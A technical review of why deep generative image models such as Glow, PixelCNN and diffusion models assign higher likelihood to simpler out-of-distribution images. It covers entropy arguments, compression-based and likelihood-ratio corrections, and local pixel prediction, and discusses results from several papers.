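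Kim and colleagues also tested ten sets of embeddings, which are vectors that a pretrained network computes from images or text. The flow beat all six deep baselines on nine of them. Its AUROC ranged from 95.3% on CIFAR-10 embeddings to 50.1% on embeddings of IMDb film reviews. On SVHN embeddings it was 58.4%, compared with 57.7% for the best baseline. The normal and anomalous examples in each test come from the same dataset, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show whether the flow can distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

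### How dimension enlarges a likelihood gap

The paper's theory starts from a model that has learned the normal data's distribution P exactly. If Q is the distribution of the anomalies, then

average of log p over P − average of log p over Q = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy, the average negative log-density of a distribution under itself, which is higher for more varied data. The left side is negative, meaning that anomalies get higher likelihoods on average, when P's entropy exceeds Q's by more than the KL divergence. Now suppose that the d features of P are independent and all follow one distribution p, and that every feature of Q follows q. The right side becomes

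d · [KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) − H(p)]

The bracketed term determines whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution images get higher likelihoods, and the average difference in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the dimension d. Variation between individual images grows only as √d, so the ranking becomes more certain as d grows.

In the earlier example, the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but a variance of 0.8. In one dimension, the exact density has an AUROC of 46%, slightly below chance. With 100 independent features, the AUROC is about 13%. With 3,072, the familiar point has the higher density in fewer than one in a billion pairs of familiar and unfamiliar points.

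The general theorem, which lets features follow different distributions, is weaker. Kim and colleagues show only that a lower bound on the gap falls in proportion to d, so a growing inversion is possible but not guaranteed. To guarantee one, they require the entropy condition to hold for each feature separately. Another version allows any dependence within blocks of features but requires the blocks to be independent of one another, and blocks of pixels in a photograph are not independent.

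They tested the prediction by reducing images to a smaller number of nearly independent components with independent component analysis, then training RealNVP on those. The table gives AUROCs as percentages, with the training set first in each pair.

| Datasets | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 23.1 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 8.4 | 11.6 | 20.4 | 34.9 |
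| CelebA / SVHN | 12.1 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 47.1 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 85.2 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 99.3 | 95.4 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 99.8 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 94.8 |

As the theory predicts, using fewer components makes inverted rankings less inverted and correct ones less reliable. But discarding components also discards information, which alone would push every AUROC towards 50%. All three inverted pairs stay below 50%, even with 30 components.

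Other results suggest that high dimension alone isn't enough to cause the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on embeddings with 1,792 features, more than half as many as CIFAR-10 has pixel values, and the unfamiliar datasets always had lower average likelihoods than the familiar ones. The flow's AUROC was 87.5% on InternetAds, which has 1,555 features, the most of any ADBench dataset. Reducing the data to 500 principal components lowered the AUROC to 81.8%, and dropping some of those components raised it to at most 85.8%.

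This theory assumes an exact density, so it doesn't address the difficulty of estimating one. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues trained flows on 10,000 points from one Gaussian and tested them against another with the same entropy and a different mean. An exact density would be higher on average at points from the training Gaussian. But as the dimension rose towards 15,000, the flows' AUROC generally fell towards 50%. Kim and colleagues don't attribute this decline to dimension alone. It disappeared when they changed the networks' activation function to a hyperbolic tangent, and swapping the two Gaussians usually gave a perfect AUROC.

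### Intrinsic dimension and correlation

To compare how strongly features are correlated in different datasets, the team estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally, and divided it by the number of features. Strong correlation makes this ratio small. Using an estimator based on each point's two nearest neighbours, they found an intrinsic dimension of 11 for CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of its 3,072 features. SVHN's is 7, or 0.2%, and MNIST's is 15, or 1.9%. For four tabular datasets in the paper, the ratio ranges from 39% to 81%.

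The ratio is an imperfect measure of correlation because it divides by the number of features, and images have many. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% have a ratio below one half. This figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the 19 datasets on which the flow ranked first or second.

The embeddings fit this account poorly. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN embeddings each have 512 features, and their estimated intrinsic dimensions are 23 and 18, or 4.5% and 3.5% of the number of features. Kim and colleagues stress that these ratios are higher than for raw pixels, but they are much closer to MNIST's ratio than to those of the four tabular datasets. The flow still did better on these embeddings than any of the deep baselines.

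As the paper acknowledges, tables and images differ in subject matter, type of anomaly and difficulty as well as in dimension and correlation, and any of these could contribute to the flow's success. Most image flows are also convolutional, while the tabular flow was not. The anomalies may matter most, because by the paper's formula, an exact density gives anomalies lower likelihoods on average, in any number of dimensions, whenever they have at least as much entropy as the normal data. Nobody can estimate the entropy of real datasets accurately enough to check how often this condition holds for the 47 tables.

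## How image complexity raises and lowers likelihood

The entropy formula for an exact density has a more general form, which holds for any trained model however well it fits. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the average log-likelihood that a model m gives to images from a distribution Q. Rearranging the definition of the KL divergence gives

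average of log m over Q = −KL(Q ‖ m) − H(Q)

The same holds for the training distribution P. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

average of log m over P − average of log m over Q = KL(Q ‖ m) − KL(P ‖ m) + H(Q) − H(P)

For a detector to work, the left side must be positive. Training helps by shrinking KL(P ‖ m), and KL(Q ‖ m) should stay large for unfamiliar images. But H(Q) − H(P), which training cannot change, is negative whenever the unfamiliar images are less varied and detailed than the training images.

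### A worked case

Suppose an image is a string of 3,072 pixel values. Each value either repeats the one before it or jumps to one of the other 255 levels with equal probability. Half the values are repeats in dataset P, and nine in ten are repeats in dataset Q. A model trained on P learns a repeat probability of 48%, close to the true 50%. It needs 1.06 bits to encode a repeat and 8.94 bits to encode a jump.

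| Bits per pixel value | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.00 | 1.27 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Average −log₂ m, the sum of the two | 5.00 | 1.85 |

The model fits Q about 500 times worse than P, measured by KL divergence, but still gives Q the higher likelihood by 3.15 bits per value, or about 9,700 bits per image. You could identify the Q images by counting repeats, since a Q image has about 2,764 and a P image has about 1,536 and rarely differs from that by as much as 100. Looking for low likelihood doesn't identify them, because every extra repeat raises the likelihood.

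The likelihoods of individual images could overlap a lot even when their averages differ. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to limit this overlap. If the average log-likelihood is higher for Q than for P by μ, and σ² is the sum of the two variances of the log-likelihood, a random Q image has a higher likelihood than a random P image with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the worked case, this bound is more than 99.9%.

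### How much of the gap is entropy

Nobody knows the entropy of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, but the average code length under any model is an upper bound on a dataset's entropy. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses about 1,020 more bits per SVHN house-number image than the Glow trained on SVHN, so at least that much of its code length is KL divergence. This penalty for fitting house numbers badly is too small to stop the CIFAR-10 model from giving them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

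Glow's score on CIFAR-10 test images is a bigger problem for the entropy explanation. It is 1.1 BPD worse than the best score reported by 2025, so at least 1.1 BPD of it comes from poor fit rather than entropy. That is as large as the whole gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Glow's scores alone can't establish that entropy causes the inversion. Models that fit CIFAR-10 more closely, such as the 2021 PixelCNN, provide better evidence because they still give SVHN higher likelihoods.

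Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem reach the same reservation with a different argument. If P and Q don't overlap, a perfect model of P gives Q images zero density, so KL(Q ‖ m) is infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy. But real models give house numbers high likelihoods, so poor fit is probably part of the problem. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wanted to compare the sizes of the KL and entropy terms but left this for later work.

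### Compressed size and likelihood

Compression can measure the complexity of a single image. A simple image needs few bits under almost any image model. These models predict each pixel from nearby pixels, and in a patch of plain wall or sky the prediction is nearly always right, whatever pictures the model trained on. PNG compression works similarly, but it predicts pixels with fixed rules instead of a trained network.

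*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports the likelihoods that Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10 gave to twelve sets of images. Single-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters, MNIST digits, clothing and house numbers, and then CIFAR-10 itself. Traffic signs and a varied set of small photographs ranked lower, and random noise ranked last.

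They also varied complexity directly. Starting from random noise, they averaged the pixels in blocks of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and so on up to 32 × 32, which leaves one flat colour, and enlarged each result to its original size. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size.

Complexity here is the size of each image after lossless compression, in bits per pixel value. Its correlation with log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. These figures pool all the datasets, including the flat colours and the noise, and such extremes tend to strengthen a correlation by widening the range. It is more telling that compressed size alone, with no trained model, separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 7.7%, close to the 8.3% for Glow's likelihood.

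Likelihood isn't merely compressed size under another name, though. Ranking by size gives an AUROC of 41.4% for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, whereas Glow's likelihood gives 62.1%. Faces compress slightly better than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet Glow finds them less likely. Serrà and colleagues isolate this extra information by subtracting the compressed size L(x) from the model's code length:

S(x) = −log₂ m(x) / d − L(x)

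where d is the number of pixel values. A high S means that the trained model encodes the image poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The score needs no further training and has no settings to tune, apart from the choice of compressor.

*What makes an image realistic?* (2024) discusses a similar idea from algorithmic information theory called randomness deficiency. It is an image's code length under a distribution minus the image's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. No one can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but it is at most the length of a compressed file of the image plus the fixed length of the decompression program.

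| AUROC in per cent, trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 2.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The last row is a check that compares CIFAR-10's test images with its training images, so a good score should stay near 50%. Serrà and colleagues compared the other datasets with the training images too, so any overfitting makes detection look better than it is. With Glow, S reaches 61.8% in the last row, which accounts for some of the 73.6% on CIFAR-100.

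The choice of compressor also matters more than the paper suggests. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, S has an AUROC of 99.7% using FLIF, 84.1% using PNG and 49.3% using JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN with PNG, the paper reports 95.0% in one place and 78.7% in another. Kim and Yoon later measured 87.2% using PNG and Glow, and 79.4% using ResFlow.

### Why a likelihood ratio removes the entropy term

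Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also subtract a second code length, but theirs comes from a trained network. They assume that an image has two independent parts, a background and a semantic part that carries the patterns specific to the training data. The likelihood is then the product p(background) × p(semantic), and the background can dominate it. In FashionMNIST and MNIST images, the share of black pixels correlated at 0.85 with PixelCNN++'s log-likelihood, and MNIST digits have more black around them than FashionMNIST clothes do.

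To cancel the background, they train a second model with the same architecture on damaged training images. At randomly chosen positions, typically 10% to 20% of them, they replace the pixel value with another picked at random. This destroys much of the semantic structure and leaves the background statistics roughly intact. The score is the difference

log m(x) − log r(x)

where r is the background model, and a low value marks an image as unfamiliar. Over ten training runs, the average AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 8.9% to 99.4%. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN it rose from 9.5% to 93.1%. Neither result used the test's unfamiliar images for tuning, but Ren and colleagues did choose the damage rate with the help of other unfamiliar images, such as greyscale copies of CIFAR-10.

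They first studied DNA, where a classifier trained on known bacteria will encounter uncatalogued species. A density model's likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases in a sequence, which varies between bacteria from 16.5% to 75%. The ratio reduced that dependence and raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%. Likelihood alone already performed better than chance, so this failure is milder than the one on images, but it comes from a similar confounder.

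Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why such corrections work. Applying their equation to both models gives

average of [log m − log r] over Q = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ m)

The entropy of Q appears in both averages and cancels. The same happens for P, so the ratio ranks P above Q on average exactly when

KL(Q ‖ m) − KL(P ‖ m) > KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(P ‖ r)

Moving from P to Q must worsen the trained model's fit more than the reference's. Serrà and colleagues' score satisfies the same equation if we treat the compressor as a model with r(x) = 2^(−bits).

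In the worked case, the corrected score depends heavily on the reference. If the reference gives repeats a 70% probability, the trained model encodes P images with 0.12 fewer bits per value than the reference and Q images with 0.41 more, so the corrected score flags Q. If the reference gives repeats a 30% probability, the trained model uses 0.12 fewer bits per value on P and 0.57 fewer on Q, so Q again scores as more familiar than P. Entropy cancels with both references, but only the first is useful for detecting Q.

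This problem occurs in real detectors. Kim and Yoon tested both corrections with two flows, using PNG as the compressor. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with the training set first in each pair.

| Flow and datasets | Raw likelihood | Minus compressed size | Ratio to background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 8.1 | 87.2 | 84.8 |
| Glow, SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.2 | 52.7 | 10.8 |
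| Glow, MNIST / FashionMNIST | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.8 |
| ResFlow, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 2.6 | 79.4 | 85.1 |
| ResFlow, SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 96.4 |
| ResFlow, MNIST / FashionMNIST | 97.9 | 34.1 | 8.7 |

Both corrections fix the well-known failure, but each also fails on a pair of datasets where raw likelihood had worked. Which pair depends on the flow model. Someone who doesn't know in advance whether the unfamiliar images will be simpler or more complex than the training images can't tell whether to apply the correction.

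### The same ranking inside one dataset

If complexity drives likelihood, likelihood should also track complexity within a single dataset. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several networks. They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Images that make small JPEG files ranked high. The correlation between density and this measure of simplicity was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer that predicts pixels. A cruder measure, which counts an image as simpler when neighbouring pixels differ less in brightness on average, gave lower correlations of 0.55 for PixelCNN++ and 0.49 for the diffusion model, and again 0.73 for iGPT.

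The networks' likelihoods also correlate with one another. The correlation between PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model is 0.89, even though the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet and was given enlarged copies of the CIFAR-10 images.

Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to I-JEPA and DINOv2, which learn image features without labels. These networks don't define a density, so they constructed one by treating the features as Gaussian and measuring how much the network stretches or shrinks volume around each image. This generalizes a flow's log-determinant to networks that aren't invertible, but the result doesn't necessarily integrate to one. I-JEPA's ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with JPEG simplicity.

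In Glow, the log-determinant accounts for nearly all of the likelihood ranking of CIFAR-10 images. Its correlation with the total log-likelihood is 0.9975, compared with 0.59 for the Gaussian term. But variation in the log-determinant can't be the only reason flows give simple images higher likelihood, because constant-volume Glow, whose log-determinant is the same for every image, also gives SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

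#### Training on complex images only

The models might assign higher density to simple images because CIFAR-10 contains many of them. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the tenth of the training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. They then trained models on the single lowest-density image, which was the same for PixelCNN++, iGPT and Glow. The table gives the correlation between each new model's ranking and that of the fully trained model. Where there are two figures, they come from two points in training.

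| Training data | iGPT | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex tenth | 0.80, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| One complex image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Training on only the most complex tenth of the images recreates the ranking in all three models, so the models don't need to train on simple images to give them higher likelihood. A single training image is enough for iGPT and Glow, but PixelCNN++ trained on one image ranks others by how much they resemble it in colour and texture. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfits these details, which seems plausible but is untested.

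Glow's architecture favours simple images to some extent before any training, while iGPT and PixelCNN++ acquire the preference during training. Even a cluttered photograph has many neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so a network may learn from a single picture that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A network that has learned this will give smooth images high likelihoods whatever they show.

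#### An exception and a doubtful result

DINOv2 doesn't fit the pattern on CIFAR-10, where its ranking is almost uncorrelated with those of the diffusion model (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) and iGPT (−0.02). Lu and colleagues attribute this to enlarging CIFAR-10's images to DINOv2's input size. On ImageNet pictures of eagles, which don't need enlarging, DINOv2's ranking correlates with those of I-JEPA and the diffusion model at 0.54 to 0.57, and all three rank images with small JPEG files higher. Enlargement can't be the whole reason, because I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged CIFAR-10 images and still produced the usual ranking.

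The paper also reports that a correction like Serrà and colleagues' leaves the ranking nearly unchanged. A score combining Glow's likelihood with JPEG size still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and 0.98 with PixelCNN++'s ranking. Lu and colleagues conclude that such corrections can improve detection without removing the underlying bias.

The paper doesn't give a formula for the combined score, so this result is weak evidence against the correction until someone repeats the test with a stated formula. The paper's JPEG measure is larger for simpler images, so adding it to the log-likelihood, as the label "Glow+JPEG complexity" suggests, would strengthen the bias. Subtracting it with too much weight would reverse the ranking. The instability across datasets is a better reason to doubt the correction.

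### Blurred and cartoon-like images

Diffusion models allow a different test, which is to search for the highest-density images and look at them. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that runs the usual denoising process from random noise down to a chosen noise level. It then drops the randomness and follows only the average direction of the remaining steps, which leads towards a peak of the density. The sampler finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, but in every model they tried, its images had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples.

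None of these images looked like the training data. Switching at a high noise level gave nearly blank images, at a moderate level cartoon-like drawings, and at a low level blurred photographs. The training sets, which included photographs of faces and churches, contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such images, because they lie outside the model's typical set.

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred real test photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Log-likelihood and PNG file size had a correlation of −97%, meaning that images with smaller files tended to have higher likelihood. But the sample included 192 images at each of seven blur strengths, so six-sevenths of the images were blurred copies, and much of the correlation reflects the blurring.

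*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) avoids this problem by using generated images without added blur. The images came from EDM2, a diffusion model for 512 × 512 images that works on a compressed representation instead of pixels. The negative log-density had a correlation of up to 84% with the PNG size of the finished image, compared with 29% for a measure based on intrinsic dimension. The correlation peaked partway through denoising, so the 84% figure applies to the density of slightly noisy representations, not final images.

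The paper also introduces Density Guidance, a method that controls detail by changing the generating equation so that the log-density takes chosen values as the image is generated. Raising the density gives smoother images of much the same scene, and lowering it adds texture. Density therefore depends on the amount of detail even within one model and with the subject nearly fixed. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) finds the same effect in rectified flow, a newer training method related to flow matching, and adjusts its test for memorized images by a power of their compressed size.

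### Adding noise on purpose

Blurring an image removes detail and raises its likelihood, while adding noise lowers it. Kim and Yoon added enough Gaussian noise to SVHN to push its likelihoods below CIFAR-10's. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the noise that reversed the order raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, compared with 0.06262 for CIFAR-10. An increase of that size corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0064, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

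Such faint noise has a large effect because a density model has to encode it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s levels has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe s²) bits per pixel value, and an image distribution with independent noise added has at least as much entropy as the noise. At the strongest setting in Kim and Yoon's test, 0.02 or about five levels, the noise has an entropy of 4.4 bits. Any density model therefore needs at least 4.4 BPD on average for the noisy house numbers. The 2018 Glow needed 3.464 for CIFAR-10, so noise this strong must reverse the ranking and give the house numbers the lower average likelihood.

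Kim and Yoon prove a sharper version, which also counts the entropy that the images had before. If Q′ is Q with noise of variance σ² added, the average log-likelihood of P exceeds that of Q′ by at least

(d/2) · log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ m)

in natural-log units. The bound rises with σ. It leaves out KL(Q′ ‖ m), which can't be negative but which nobody can compute without knowing Q.

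The experiment confirms that raising entropy can lower likelihood enough to reverse the ranking. It is weaker evidence for why clean SVHN ranked so high, because noise also makes house numbers less like any natural image, which probably raises the KL term too. Another of Kim and Yoon's tests suggests that entropy isn't the only factor. They scored pure Gaussian noise of increasing strength with Glow models trained on different datasets. The CelebA model began to reject the noise at about the same low strength as the SVHN model, well before the CIFAR-10 model did, even though Kim and Yoon consider CelebA and CIFAR-10 comparable in entropy.

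#### A detector that adds noise

Using this for detection would require adding noise only to the unfamiliar images, which means knowing which ones they are. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), addresses this with a second network, a ResNet-152 classifier already trained on ImageNet. SPEM passes every training image through this network and stores the resulting feature vectors. For a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the image's feature vector and any stored vector. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), so images less similar to the training set get more noise. The score is the flow's likelihood of the noisy image.

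With ResFlow, this raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 2.6% to 99.2%. Kim and Yoon also tried giving the flow only noise scaled by the similarity, without the image, and this reached 99.4%. They take this as evidence that entropy, not what an image shows, determines which images a flow gives higher likelihood.

The noise-only result is simpler to explain. The only information the flow receives about the image is the strength of the noise, which λ sets. Stronger noise gets a lower likelihood, so the likelihood indicates the value of λ. Similarity alone, without the flow, has an AUROC of 99.5% on this pair.

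| AUROC in per cent, ResFlow | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 2.6 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 2.8 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 63.5 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 88.0 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.5 |

SPEM beats similarity alone on only one of the study's ten pairs, by 0.03 percentage points, so nearly all of its success on these benchmarks comes from the encoder. The encoder was trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs that the flow was not trained on and that includes many animals and vehicles, the subjects of CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this difference and don't claim that SPEM improves on similarity. They tested three encoders, but all were trained on ImageNet, so the tests don't show how well SPEM would work with features learned from the training set alone.

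They tested whether the flow contributed by replacing the real similarities with random numbers that were slightly higher on average for familiar images. The random numbers alone separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 76%. Adding the flow's likelihood raised that to between 78% and 82% for models trained on SVHN. But those models reach more than 99% on the same pairs without the random numbers, so adding them made a working detector worse. In a test with real similarities, on MNIST digits with fifteen kinds of synthetic damage, SPEM's largest gain over similarity alone was 0.9 percentage points.

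## What density networks learn from pixels

Networks with very different designs assign higher likelihood to simple images than to complex ones, so the cause is probably something they all learn. The most likely candidate is the relation between a pixel and its neighbours. Nearly all of a model's likelihood comes from predicting pixels from their surroundings, and almost none comes from recognizing the object in the picture. Predicting pixels this way works on house numbers as well as on animals and vehicles.

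### Bits for the label and bits for the pixels

CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so a class label holds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Conditioning an exact model on the label therefore shortens its code for an image by at most that much on average. The PixelCNN that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needs 3.12 bits per dimension, or about 9,600 bits per image, so the label accounts for at most one bit in 2,900.

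A label leaves out an object's outline, pose and position. To measure how much all such large-scale structure contributes to likelihood, Zhang and colleagues trained a local PixelCNN that predicts each pixel from only 24 earlier ones: three rows of seven above it and three pixels to its left. Its samples have plausible textures but show no recognizable objects.

| Trained on | Images scored | Full PixelCNN, BPD | Local PixelCNN, BPD |
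|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

On CIFAR-10, context outside the small window reduces the code length by 0.13 BPD, or about 400 bits per image, which is 4% of the total. On SVHN it gives no reduction. The local model cannot represent a whole animal or digit, yet it encodes SVHN's house numbers in 1.12 fewer BPD than CIFAR-10 images, a gap of 3,400 bits per image. The full model's larger-scale structure narrows that gap by only 400 bits, so SVHN still gets the higher likelihood.

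A local model can also compress pictures much larger than those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues built a lossless compressor from a local model trained on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images and applied it to ImageNet photographs averaging 500 × 374 pixels. It needed 3.24 BPD, compared with 3.51 for FLIF and 5.12 for PNG. The same design trained on shrunken ImageNet pictures did slightly worse, at 3.29.

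### Features that natural images share

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, tested how little information is needed to reproduce Glow's ranking of images. They measured how much each pixel differs from the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. In CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small photographs, these differences cluster around zero, most tightly in SVHN. A score based on a histogram of the differences had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. For a small Glow that treats an image as sixteen unrelated 8 × 8 patches, the correlation was above 0.95.

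They also separated an image's content from its texture with a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The waves' amplitudes determine how much coarse and fine detail there is, and their phases determine where the edges fall. A picture that combines one image's amplitudes with another's phases looks mostly like the image that supplied the phases. However, its likelihood under Glow had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the phases.

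The choice of training set has surprisingly little effect on how Glow models rank images by likelihood. Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' tests, the Glow trained on SVHN gave a house number a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image in 98.3% of random pairings, and the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 did so in 91.2%. The first result counts as excellent detection and the second as a severe failure, even though the two models order the images in nearly the same way, because house numbers are out-of-distribution only for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

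A general model can perform almost as well as a specialized one. The Glow trained on a million Tiny Images scores 3.41 BPD on CIFAR-10, against 3.40 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a difference of about 30 bits per image. Removing the CIFAR pictures from Tiny Images changed the results little. Specialized training helps more on SVHN, where the specialized model scores 2.07 BPD and the general one 2.34.

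### How a coupling layer predicts hidden pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside flows to see how they acquire this skill. Each coupling layer in RealNVP uses a mask to hide the values it will change from its network. With t for the shift and s for the log-scale, the update is

new value = (hidden value + t) · exp(s)

Large scales raise the likelihood by increasing the log-determinant, but they also lower it by pushing z away from the centre of the Gaussian. The layer can use a large scale without lowering the likelihood overall only where the hidden value plus t is close to zero, so −t has to be a good prediction of the hidden value.

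In a flow with a single such layer, the best scale is one divided by the typical prediction error. Halving the error then raises the log-likelihood by one bit per hidden value. When the mask hides half of a CIFAR-10 image, the gain is 1,536 bits, more than 400 times the information in the class label.

The usual checkerboard mask makes prediction easy because the pixels above, below and beside each hidden pixel stay visible. RealNVP and Glow also use masks that hide whole channels, but only after a step that moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, so the network still predicts pixels from their neighbours. When Kirichenko and colleagues ran an image of a face through a RealNVP trained on ImageNet, the first layers predicted the hidden pixels very closely. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of one colour, which explains how a flow gives simple images high likelihood.

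A flow trained on faces does learn something about them. Kirichenko and colleagues used a RealNVP trained on CelebA to map images to latent variables z, replaced the values for a central 10 × 10 square with random ones, and mapped the result back to an image. The flow drew part of a face in the square, even when the image was a house number from SVHN, and reproduced the surroundings almost perfectly. Yet the flow still usually assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CelebA images, with an AUROC of 6.3% for detecting SVHN as out-of-distribution.

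#### Layers that pass information to one another

A horizontal mask hides the top or bottom half of an image, leaving most hidden pixels without visible neighbours that would help predict them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP with such masks on FashionMNIST and gave it MNIST digits. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. The second then reconstructed the top half almost perfectly from the bottom, although the model had not been trained on digits.

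The flow's first layer encodes information about the top half of the image into the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation. It works for any image with enough structure, so the flow can assign high likelihood to digits without having a model of digits. They suspect it also happens with ordinary masks, where it is harder to see.

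#### Other masks and narrower networks

If these two mechanisms cause the failure, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared masks in RealNVPs of identical size, each with eight coupling layers. With checkerboard masks, MNIST had higher likelihoods than FashionMNIST, and SVHN had higher likelihoods than CelebA. Horizontal masks narrowed both gaps. A cycle mask updates one quarter of the image at a time from the previous quarter, so information must pass through the other quarters before it returns to where it started. With this mask, FashionMNIST had a higher average likelihood than MNIST, but CelebA remained slightly below SVHN.

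They also inserted a bottleneck, a narrow layer that limits how many numbers the network can pass forward, so that it can't copy its input. In networks trained on FashionMNIST, bottlenecks of 100, 50 and 10 numbers all gave FashionMNIST images higher likelihoods than MNIST images, and narrowing the bottleneck lowered MNIST's likelihoods without lowering FashionMNIST's. In networks trained on CelebA, bottlenecks of 150, 80 and 30 numbers improved the ranking, but SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images.

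Restricting the flow's ability to copy pixels has the predicted effect, which supports the proposed mechanism. These interventions only partly succeed on colour images, so the flow may have other ways to use local regularities.

### Models without coupling layers

Co-adaptation and the mask-based remedies are specific to flows with coupling layers, but local prediction also occurs in other models. A PixelCNN has neither coupling layers nor a latent vector z, yet its local version shows the full likelihood inversion, giving out-of-distribution images higher likelihood than in-distribution ones.

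Diffusion models learn a similar skill by removing noise. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet to generate 256 × 256 images. They scored each image by the model's error in removing added noise, which approximates its likelihood bound. The score did badly at detecting close-up photographs of textures, and the model often restored noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on that dataset. The score was decent at detecting plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist.

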